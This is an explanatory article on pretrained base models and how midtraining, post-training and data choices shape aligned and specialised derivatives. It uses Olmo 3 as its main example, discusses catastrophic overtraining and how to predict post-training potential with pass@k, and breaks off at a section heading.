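# Pretrained Base Models and the Aligned and Specialised Models Made from Them

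## What a base model is and how other models are made from it

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text. It is the product of pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage in building a language model. It is not yet an assistant, and it may or may not answer a question. Developers turn it into an assistant through several further rounds of training, together called post-training. Nearly every chatbot and reasoning model in use is a derivative of a base model, as are most models for a single field such as medicine.

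### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

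Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of T tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

or, in words, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token, given all the text before it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) works through the formula on "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Suppose that after "The quick brown fox" a model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.9. That token then adds about 0.11 to the sum. Had the model given it 0.01, the token would add 4.6. The logarithm is mostly a convenience. The probability of a whole sentence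 is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is a minute number, and logarithms turn the product into a sum without changing which model comes out best.

The formula covers whole documents, even though it predicts one token at a time. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that the average loss multiplied by the length of the text equals minus the log-probability of the entire text. It also shows that this total cannot fall below the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model. No model can reliably predict which of two equally natural words an author will choose. But a model can use everything in the preceding text that bears on the next word, and in a chemistry paper or a court judgment that takes a good deal of chemistry or law.

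### Continuing a text and answering a question

A base model's training loss does not specifically reward answering questions. Given the question "Which planet has the most moons?", for example, a base model might continue with "Which planet is closest to the Sun? Which planet spins on its side?", because quiz questions on web pages are usually followed by more quiz questions. A post-trained model would answer that it is Saturn. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, uses much the same example, with capital cities, and concludes that the base model already has the knowledge but lacks the behaviour.

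Lambert (2025), a textbook on post-training titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from that same base, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the correct name, and post-training changed the rest of the output.

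Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that the most likely continuation need not be the correct one, even when the training text is excellent. Good textbooks deliberately print wrong answers and then explain the mistake, and the three found such passages in an open pretraining corpus, including one on a common error in applying supply and demand. A base model that continues "Answer:" with a wrong option may therefore be reproducing a worked mistake, and they argue that researchers should not treat base models' outputs as genuine attempts at a correct answer. This warning seems right for single outputs, but it is easy to take too far. In the right sort of document, the correct answer usually is the most likely continuation, and some base models solve about four in five of the school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

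### Getting a base model to do a task

To get an answer from a base model, the user writes the start of a document in which the answer comes next. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of how well language models reproduce people's survey answers, ended the base model's prompt with "My choice is Letter:", so that little except a letter was likely to follow. It gave the post-trained version an instruction that framed the model as a survey participant.

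Worked examples in the prompt do more. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, OpenAI put as many solved examples as would fit before each new problem, typically 10 to 100, without changing the model's weights. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces the layout. The prompt gives "sea otter => loutre de mer", perhaps followed by more pairs, and ends with "cheese =>", so the obvious continuation is the French word for cheese. The gain from examples varies by task and can be small. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with an instruction alone, 84.0 with one example and 85.0 with several. The GPT-3 paper deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from such examples or only recognises one it encountered in pretraining.

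*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used the same idea to make a base model act as an assistant with only a prompt. Its method, URIAL, puts the same text before every question. The text describes a helpful, polite, honest and harmless AI assistant, then gives three sample questions with well-written answers. Researchers disagree about how good an assistant this makes. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared base models prompted this way with their fine-tuned versions, using MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers another language model grades out of ten. The fine-tuned versions almost always scored higher, with exceptions for some base models, such as Llama-2-70B. With the URIAL prompt, the base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.5, scoring 8.2 for extracting information and 5.55 for coding.

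More surprisingly, the same comparison showed that a base model could follow instructions with no examples in its prompt, given suitable decoding settings (the rules for picking a token from the probabilities). A base model can evidently produce assistant-like text, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

### One model through every stage

Few developers publish enough for readers to follow how a model was made from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. The following steps turned the larger version, which has 32 billion weights, into a reasoning model called Olmo 3 Think.

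- **Pretraining** took in 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Out came a model that can continue almost any kind of document.
- **Midtraining** kept the same objective but switched to 100 billion tokens of selected text, with a large share of mathematics, code and question-answering. The team ran it twice in parallel and merged the resulting models. The model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7, on a small fraction of the tokens that pretraining had used.
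- **Long-context extension**, another 100 billion tokens with many long documents among them, produced a model that can handle about 65,000 tokens at a time. The mathematics score fell back to 61.4. This model is Olmo 3 Base.
- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** took in about 2.25 million example prompts with the responses the model should give, reasoning included. Out came a model that treats a prompt as a request and works towards an answer.
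- **Preference optimisation** took in pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and made the model more likely to produce the better kind. The method here was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs themselves.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** took in problems whose answers a program can check. The model generated its own attempts, and training made the successful ones more likely. Out came a model that is right more often on such problems.

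Ettinger and colleagues tested the model after each post-training stage, and again after a longer run of reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 Think:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | After longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
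| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Knowledge scores hardly change across these columns, while scores for following exact instructions nearly double. The table starts after SFT, though, so it may leave out the largest gain. On the MATH benchmark, the base model scored 43.8 and the SFT model 95.6. These scores are not directly comparable, because the test conditions differed and the SFT model could use up to 32,768 tokens to work through its answers. The difference is equally consistent with SFT teaching the model mathematics and with SFT teaching it to write out its reasoning and so use mathematics it already had.

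Two further facts about Olmo 3 make it harder to separate what the model gained in pretraining from what it gained in post-training. Its midtraining data included instructions and reasoning traces to prepare it for post-training, so the base model had already been trained on assistant-like text. Other companies' models also wrote much of the post-training data. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B supplied many of the SFT responses. In the preference pairs, the better response came from Qwen3 32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025), a post by Lambert on the release. Some of Olmo 3 Think's abilities may therefore come from another model's pretraining.

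### Assistants and specialists

A developer can make many models from one base. The institute also made Olmo 3 Instruct from Olmo 3 Base, and this model answers briefly without writing out its reasoning. It made a group of smaller RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base, without first training it on demonstrations.

Think and Instruct are aligned derivatives, here meaning general assistants whose training aims to make them behave as users and developers want. A specialised derivative has a narrower purpose, such as medicine, programming or a language that was scarce in the original training data. Its developers may give a base model more next-token training on text from the new field, which is called continued pretraining, or they may fine-tune it on examples of the task. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that fine-tuning a model for a specialised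 field can take only hours on a single high-end GPU with methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

The two kinds overlap. A hospital may well build its model from a finished assistant, which was itself made from a base model. The new training can then weaken whatever the assistant's developers taught it about refusing dangerous requests.

### Open weights and open training data

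How much outsiders can study a model depends on what its developer releases. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude are closed, so outsiders can send requests to the company's servers but can't download the weights. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma have open weights, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and further train them, but their developers keep the training data and code private. For a small third group, which includes Olmo, Stanford's Marin and the Apertus models, the developers also publish the training data.

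Open weights are enough to make a derivative but not to find out where its abilities came from. If a Qwen model improves at mathematics after reinforcement learning, an outsider cannot rule out that the test questions were in its midtraining data. Ettinger and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing their own midtraining data. They cite experiments in which spurious rewards improved a model as much as true ones, which such contamination could explain. For the RL-Zero models, they checked the reinforcement-learning data against the pretraining and midtraining data and removed the overlap.

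Open-weight releases also do not always include the base model. Alibaba released the finished Qwen3 32B but not its base, which Interconnects guessed was "likely for competitive reasons". Outsiders cannot directly compare such a model with its base.

### What was settled before post-training began

Developers spend most of a model's training time on the base model, which is one indication of how much of the finished model's ability and character they fix before post-training. The first version of Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days, including about 47 for the base model. For DeepSeek R1, Lambert puts the reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model.

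The compute spent on a training stage is a poor measure of that stage's influence on the final model. Lambert starts from the view that a base model sets most of the final model's potential and post-training draws it out, as a racing team spends a season improving a car around a fixed chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed essentially only the post-training. One could equally cite this result as evidence of how much post-training matters. Lambert also expects his view to hold mainly for lighter post-training recipes, now that frontier developers spend far more on reinforcement learning.

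A model's character is its set of dispositions, such as whether it flatters, what it refuses and which values its choices reflect. The persona selection model is an influential but still hypothetical account of how character arises from the base model. Marks and colleagues proposed it in 2026, and *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people and fictional characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) draws the implication that the assistant's values would then come from fragments of many speakers in the training data, including some whose values nobody would have chosen for it.

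The answer could well differ for ability and for character. Over the last stretch of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, its safety score rose by almost 15 points while its MMLU score rose by one, which suggests that late training changes conduct more easily than knowledge. But a safety test measures how a model responds to particular prompts. A model could score well and still keep dispositions from pretraining that appear in situations the test left out, or after it is fine-tuned again.

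## What makes a good base model: data, scale and the last stages of training

Developers want a base model that they can turn into good aligned or specialised models, and a high score for the base model is only a partial guide to whether they can. They choose the model's size, the amount and kind of text it is trained on, and what happens in the last few per cent of training. Olmo 3 shows the effect of these choices unusually well because the Allen Institute for AI released saved versions of both sizes of the model, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, from the end of every stage.

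### Size and amount of text

For a given amount of computing, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The usual rule of thumb, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, is about 20 tokens for each weight (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*). Developers now use far more. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 1.8 trillion tokens, 13 times the recommended amount, and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, more than 90 times. Olmo 3 7B had about 42 times the recommended amount and Olmo 3 32B about nine times. The rule minimises the cost of training but does not include the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model is cheaper to run, so it can make sense to train one on much more text than the rule suggests.

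Training on more text brings diminishing returns. *EvoLM* (2025) trained models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion weights on between 10 and 320 billion tokens. The largest model kept improving for slightly longer than the others, but its scores had also levelled off by 320 billion tokens. Extra weights were of little use without enough text. When models were pretrained on few tokens, small ones could outscore larger ones after post-training, and the 4-billion-weight model pulled ahead only at around 160 billion tokens.

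Size seems to matter more for factual knowledge than for mathematics. Olmo 3 32B scored 75.3 on questions from the quiz show Jeopardy and the 7B model scored 60.4, while their average mathematics scores were closer, at 61.9 and 54.7. Apertus 70B, an open model trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 77.2 on Jeopardy but only 39.7 on mathematics. Apertus and Olmo differ in too many ways for this to be a clean experiment, but the 7B Olmo's 15-point lead in mathematics over a model with ten times as many weights probably comes from its training data.

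### From web crawl to training text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from crawls up to the end of 2024. They removed pages that were spam, adult, repetitive, of extreme length or not in English, which left 38.8 billion.

They then removed duplicates in three passes. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining documents. Near copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, made up 23% of what was left. The last pass cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, mostly menus, footers and other boilerplate, which made up 14% of the text. Fewer than 4% of the original documents remained, with about 8 trillion tokens in total.

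The team then deliberately put some repetition back. A small classifier scored each page for quality, and the team sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands. They discarded the lowest bands and repeated the highest up to seven times. In a trial that drew 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, repeating the best 5% of pages worked better than using the top quarter once. Repetition can evidently help when the developer chooses what to repeat, whereas in a raw crawl it depends on how often other websites copied a page.

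### The mix of sources

The final pretraining mix was 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code and about 3% web pages on mathematics, with small amounts of Wikipedia and of scientific papers in their original typesetting code. These proportions differ from those of the available text. For example, the team had 137 billion tokens of code but trained on 409 billion, repeating the code about three times on average.

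To find the proportions, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each with 30 million weights, on different mixes of data. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to test questions, in bits per byte (the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, so lower is better). They then fitted a formula for each test that predicts the score from the mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average. This mix contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. In models with a billion weights, it improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte, though scores on 13 of the 54 tests got slightly worse.

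The best mix therefore depends on the tests. When the team switched to sets of tests that stressed question-answering, mathematics or code, the same procedure produced different mixes. They also report that Olmo 3 lost a little general knowledge compared with Olmo 2, which they attribute to the emphasis on science and mathematics.

Which base model is best also depends on what the developer plans to make from it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared two ways of making a model for a specialised field, and music was one of the fields tested. One model was trained on music text only during fine-tuning, while the other also had it as 2% of its pretraining text. After fine-tuning, the second model predicted new music text better, and its advantage grew with model size up to the largest tested, which had 3 billion weights. The best share of music text fell from 10% for short pretraining runs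 to 2% beyond 240 billion tokens, because by then models given larger shares had started to memorise it.

### What midtraining added

About a third of Olmo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens came from selected web pages and PDFs. The rest consisted of roughly 20 billion tokens of code, 19 billion of mathematics, 14 billion of questions with answers, 8 billion of reasoning traces (worked solutions with the thinking written out) and 6 billion of instructions with responses. The scores of both models after each stage of base training were:

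| Model and stage | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice, science | Multiple choice, other | Other question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 68.5 |
| 7B, midtraining | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| 7B, context extension | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.4 | 78.2 | 72.5 |
| 32B, pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| 32B, midtraining | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 85.7 | 79.4 |
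| 32B, context extension | 61.4 | 39.7 | 74.3 | 85.6 | 79.7 |

After midtraining, the 7B model was better at mathematics and code than the 32B model had been before midtraining, but it was still behind in both multiple-choice groups.

Part of this gain comes from lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and a model's scores tend to rise when they do, whatever text it is training on. To separate this effect from that of the new text, Ettinger and colleagues tested candidate datasets in short runs, typically with 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion of web text, and compared each with a run on web text alone. In one smaller test, synthetic reasoning data raised the GSM8K score from 18.4 to 26.8 and lowered the MMLU score from 55.2 to 53.7.

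The same trade-off appeared in full-length runs. A 100-billion-token mix without mathematics, code or reasoning traces scored 27.5 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mix, so the content of the mix accounts for most of the mathematics gain. A mix that concentrated on those three subjects scored 60.8 but lost almost 8 points on the non-science multiple-choice tests.

The team also ran a quick round of SFT on the base model trained on each candidate mix, to check that improvements carried over to the fine-tuned model. They did, but they were smaller. From the first candidate to the last, the base model's average score rose by 3.4 points and the fine-tuned model's by 2.1.

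### Longer documents and averaged weights

During pretraining and midtraining, Olmo 3 processed at most 8,192 tokens at a time. Training on longer texts takes more computation, so developers generally leave it until the final stage, context extension. In this stage, the 7B model was trained on 50 billion tokens, half as many as the 32B model. About a third of the tokens came from long documents, almost all of them academic PDFs, and the rest came from the midtraining mix. In a trial with about two thirds long documents, scores on ordinary short tests fell by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for the chosen mix.

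Long documents contain few explicit exercises in using information from far back in the text, so the team inserted some. An earlier Olmo model generated these exercises, which included counting how often a certain word had occurred in the preceding section. On RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and counting tasks, the finished 32B base scored 96.1 with 4,000 tokens of input and 79.7 with 65,000. The long-context training also lowered the mathematics scores in the table, by 5 points for the smaller model and 8 for the larger. The amount of data used for this stage varies widely between developers. Meta used 800 billion tokens to extend Llama 3.1, while NVIDIA used fewer than 20 billion for Nemotron Nano 2.

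Developers can improve a model with little extra computation by averaging each weight across several versions of it. For the 32B model, the institute averaged two midtraining runs that differed only in their random seed. The runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on mathematics, and the averaged model scored 69.7. The team also averaged the last three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from context extension. Early trials with the 7B model showed no similar gain, so the method is not guaranteed to work.

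### Midtraining as preparation for reinforcement learning

If none of a model's attempts at a problem succeeds, they all earn a reward of zero, and RLVR has nothing to reinforce. Midtraining can make the first successes possible. Qu (2026) tested this in *Primitives and Paths* on three small models, using artificial tasks that require several steps. Some models could carry out every step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning didn't improve them. After a modest amount of training on complete solutions, it did.

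Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran a controlled study of how the three stages interact. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic stories, for example about animals in a zoo. Stories with more operations are harder, and pretraining used 10 billion tokens of stories with 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, and they measured pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct.

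Reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable on stories like those in pretraining, but left pass@128 unchanged. Practice on slightly harder stories, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on those stories and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. Whether the skill carried over to a new setting, such as a school, also depended on the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning on school stories failed when pretraining contained none or only 0.1%, but succeeded with 1%. It then worked even on stories with 20 operations, although the school stories in pretraining had only two.

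Zhang and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between midtraining and reinforcement learning, with stories of 11 to 14 operations for both. They estimated the cost of reinforcement learning, expressed in tokens of ordinary training, as

$$T_{\mathrm{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\, N \, r \, L$$

where N is the number of problems, r the number of attempts at each (here 6) and L the length of an attempt (2,048 tokens). One problem therefore costs about as much as training on 20,000 tokens of text. On stories with 11 to 14 operations, spending 80% of the budget on midtraining gave the most reliable first attempts. On the harder ones, it was better to spend 80% on reinforcement learning. Midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest stories.

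These are very small models trained only on arithmetic stories, so the percentages won't transfer to ordinary models. The comparison also slightly favours midtraining, because midtraining gave the model full solutions to harder stories, while a model trained with reinforcement learning alone had to find them. But providing such solutions is much of the reason developers use midtraining.

Researchers had noticed that reinforcement learning worked well on Alibaba's Qwen models and poorly on Meta's Llama. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning in mathematics to the 3-billion-weight base models of both families. Qwen2.5 improved on every kind of test, and its correct answers gradually grew longer. Llama 3.2 gained little and got worse on GSM8K. Its answers typically opened with an empty answer box and then repeated themselves until they reached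 the length limit.

The team then ran experiments that each midtrained Llama on 20 billion tokens, changing one ingredient at a time and applying the same reinforcement learning afterwards. One collection of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro, helped a lot, while another, FineMath-4plus, made almost no difference and led to the same endless repetition. Adding long reasoning traces raised scores further but made training unstable. The team reduced the instability by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in steps.

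In their full recipe, they trained first on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical web text at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion tokens that included some worked problems, at a falling rate. They made three versions of the second stage, with long solutions, short ones or both. The 3B model's average score on four main tests rose from 10.6 for the original Llama to 21.7 after the first stage and to between 23.5 and 27.3 after the second. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on long solutions performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

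That version had the lowest score of the three before reinforcement learning and the highest after it. In a separate experiment, Llama models midtrained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the model trained on 100 billion did better afterward. Ordinary test scores did not show the benefit of the extra text, so researchers are looking for better predictors of how a model will perform after reinforcement learning.

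Wang and colleagues show that midtraining can make Llama respond to reinforcement learning as Qwen does. They cannot show that midtraining is what made Qwen different, because Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data. They ran reinforcement learning only in mathematics and only on models with 1 and 3 billion weights. Many of the long solutions used in midtraining came from DeepSeek's reasoning models, so part of the new Llama's ability may come from those models.

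### When more pretraining makes a worse derivative

Longer pretraining can make the models derived from a base model worse, as Springer and colleagues found with OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in its pretraining on the same instruction data. The base model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the final checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It performed only as well as a model with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this effect "catastrophic overtraining", although the losses here were small.

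Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and any change does some damage to what the model has learned. To test this, the team trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions of web text. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its fragility grows, so more pretraining still leads to a better fine-tuned model. Later, the added fragility outweighs the improvement, and more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

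They also prove a version of this for a much simpler system, a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Let σₙ be the strength of the n-th feature, d the number of input dimensions and γ the size of the noise. Learning the n-th feature then changes the expected loss after noise, L̃, by

$$\tilde L(t_n) - \tilde L(t_{n-1}) \;\ge\; (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

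The right-hand side is positive once σₙ is below 2dγ². From then on, each new feature is too weak to offset the extra damage that noise can do through it.

A lower learning rate in fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model also learns less of the new task. Even with the best rate for each of six fine-tuning datasets, long pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting web text for four of the datasets, and worse at the new task itself for two.

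How far this applies to larger models is uncertain. Springer and colleagues did not find the decline in the 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model's decline began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or more than 2,000 for each weight, whereas Olmo 3 7B had about 850 and the 32B model about 170. Nobody has established that this ratio is what matters, but if it is, most large models are still below the level at which the decline began.

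Later studies support parts of the finding. *EvoLM* found that the benefit of pretraining shrank, and possibly reversed, both after SFT and after reinforcement learning. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) fine-tuned OLMo checkpoints on GSM8K and found that longer pretraining can make the outcome more sensitive to small disturbances during fine-tuning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studied a related problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. Larger models lost this ability later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, and the study tentatively concludes that ordinary long pretraining would eventually cause the loss.

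The most direct reply is that the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell steadily, so the later ones had both more tokens and a lower rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling rate leaves the model in a sharper minimum, where the loss rises more steeply when the weights move, and that fine-tuning then causes more forgetting. This cannot be quite the whole explanation, because in the small-scale experiments the rate had fallen to zero for every model and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. But it suggests keeping the rate high until pretraining ends. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) advocates this and tests it on models of up to a billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens. If that is right, a developer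 who lowers the rate to get a better base model may be getting a worse starting point for fine-tuning.

### How much of an assistant is already in the base

The label "base" is used loosely. Olmo 3 Base was trained on instructions and reasoning traces, and on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit discussions. Its developers label about 58 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens as synthetic. Qwen3 rewrote much of the mathematics data, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced some of the reasoning data. Wang and colleagues say that adding instruction data before post-training is increasingly common.

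Developers have good reason to include instructions and reasoning traces in the training mix. When Ettinger and colleagues left them out of a trial mix, the base model did worse in every group of tests, and its mathematics score fell from 48.7 to 43.1.

A base model can also pick up an assistant's style from ordinary web pages. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Olmo 3's web text runs to the end of 2024, so it must include pages that people wrote with a chatbot. These pages are hard to count because few are labelled. The filters described above do not target them, and the quality classifier may give them high scores, because its examples of good text included WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and UltraChat, a set of dialogues that ChatGPT generated. The developers repeated high-scoring pages, so the model may have seen some of this text more than once. Some pretraining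 text also describes how AI systems behave, which may affect the character of the finished assistant.

This makes base models hard to compare. A difference in their mathematics scores may mostly reflect a difference in midtraining. The 32-billion-weight model from Stanford's Marin project scored 25.8 in mathematics before its final training phase and 49.3 after it, and both versions could reasonably be called base models. Olmo 3 32B scored more than 20 points higher at both stages. That gap would nearly disappear if Olmo's early version were compared with Marin's late one, and would roughly double if Olmo's late version were compared with Marin's early one.

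Answer format can affect a model's test score as much as ability does. Google's Gemma 3 27B base scored 12.4 on CoQA when it had to write its answers and 95.8 on a multiple-choice version of the same test. It could evidently find the answers but probably wrote them in a form that the scoring did not accept. In one Olmo 3 trial, the team left in the special markers that separate chat turns. The model then printed these markers in its answers, which the scoring program could no longer read, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to zero.

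Comparisons between a base model and its derivative have the same problem. If the base model has already trained on instructions, the difference between the two understates what instruction data contributed. An experiment that applies reinforcement learning "directly to the base model" may start from a model already trained on thousands of worked solutions. With Olmo 3, researchers can start from the checkpoint before midtraining, but for Llama and Qwen, outsiders have at most the final base model.

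## Measuring a base model before post-training it

Post-training a large model is expensive, so a developer choosing among several base models, or several checkpoints of one, wants to know in advance which will become the best derivative. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, call this the model's post-training potential. This potential differs from the model's current ability. In the OctoThinker experiments, the midtrained Llama with the lowest score before reinforcement learning had the highest score after it.

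### Why the usual scores are a poor guide

Developers usually compare base models on multiple-choice tests of knowledge such as MMLU. Li and colleagues found a weak correlation between base models' scores on such tests and their finished versions' scores on HealthBench, where a model writes free-text replies to medical questions and a grader checks each reply against a list of criteria. A base model can contain the right medical facts and still need a lot of training before it gives advice that is complete, suitably cautious and in the format the user wanted.

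Programming tests gave more erratic results. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, took ten open base models and the finished model that each developer had made from its base. It ranked the finished models by their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model works as an agent. The model receives a report of a fault in a real software project, then reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps until the project's tests pass. The study compared this ranking with the base models' ranking on ordinary programming tests, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It did the same for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

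| Test of the base model | Correlation with SWE-bench Verified | Correlation with Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short functions) | −0.394 | −0.571 |
| MBPP (writing short functions) | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| CRUXEval-I (inferring a program's input) | 0.394 | 0.201 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.758 | 0.523 |
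| RepoBench (completing code that depends on other files) | 0.830 | 0.505 |

A developer who chose a base model by its HumanEval score would evidently have learned very little about how well it would do as an agent. The negative correlations don't show that models with better scores make worse agents, because with only ten models, chance alone can produce a correlation of −0.4.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the easier tests fail because their scores are too close together. The ten base models scored between 67.2 and 86.0 on MBPP, while their finished versions ranged from 38.8 to 80.6 on SWE-bench Verified. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores were even closer together on RepoBench, from 73.2 to 82.8, yet it gave the best ranking of the six tests. The kind of task probably matters more. RepoBench and CRUXEval-O both require a model to follow code someone else wrote, which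 is also much of the work in repairing a software project.

Testing base models directly on SWE-bench Verified doesn't work either. Yu and colleagues tested six, and five solved no tasks, including the base of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose finished version solves 80.6%. The base of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 20.2%, although its finished version ranked only fourth of the six. They think the Qwen base was simply more familiar with text in the format that agents use.

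### Counting successes over many attempts

A base model that fails at a problem once may succeed on another attempt, which is why researchers often measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Nobody knows p exactly, though, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives a result that is too low on average. OpenAI researchers published an estimator without this bias in 2021, along with HumanEval. One collects n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the number c that are correct, and calculates

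$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, include none of the correct ones.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 64 attempts. For k = 1, the formula gives 2/64, or about 3%. For k = 32, the fraction is (32 × 31)/(64 × 63), or 0.246, so pass@32 is about 75%. (The simpler formula gives 64%.) On an ordinary test this model would seem unable to solve the problem, but reinforcement learning that samples 32 attempts would usually produce at least one success to reinforce.

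An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Two successes in 64 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 0.4% and 11%, and so with a pass@32 between about 11% and 97%. Averaging over hundreds of problems removes most of this uncertainty, but a precise estimate for a single problem requires many more samples.

Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a pass@16 of 99%, so Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successful attempts. Qu's own experiments show that a low score can mislead too, because a pass@64 of zero on one set of problems doesn't prove that training will have no successes to reinforce. A version of Google's Gemma-3-1B solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet reinforcement learning raised its success rate on such problems to 48%. The training logs show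 that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, and those few successes were enough for it to start learning.

### Coverage

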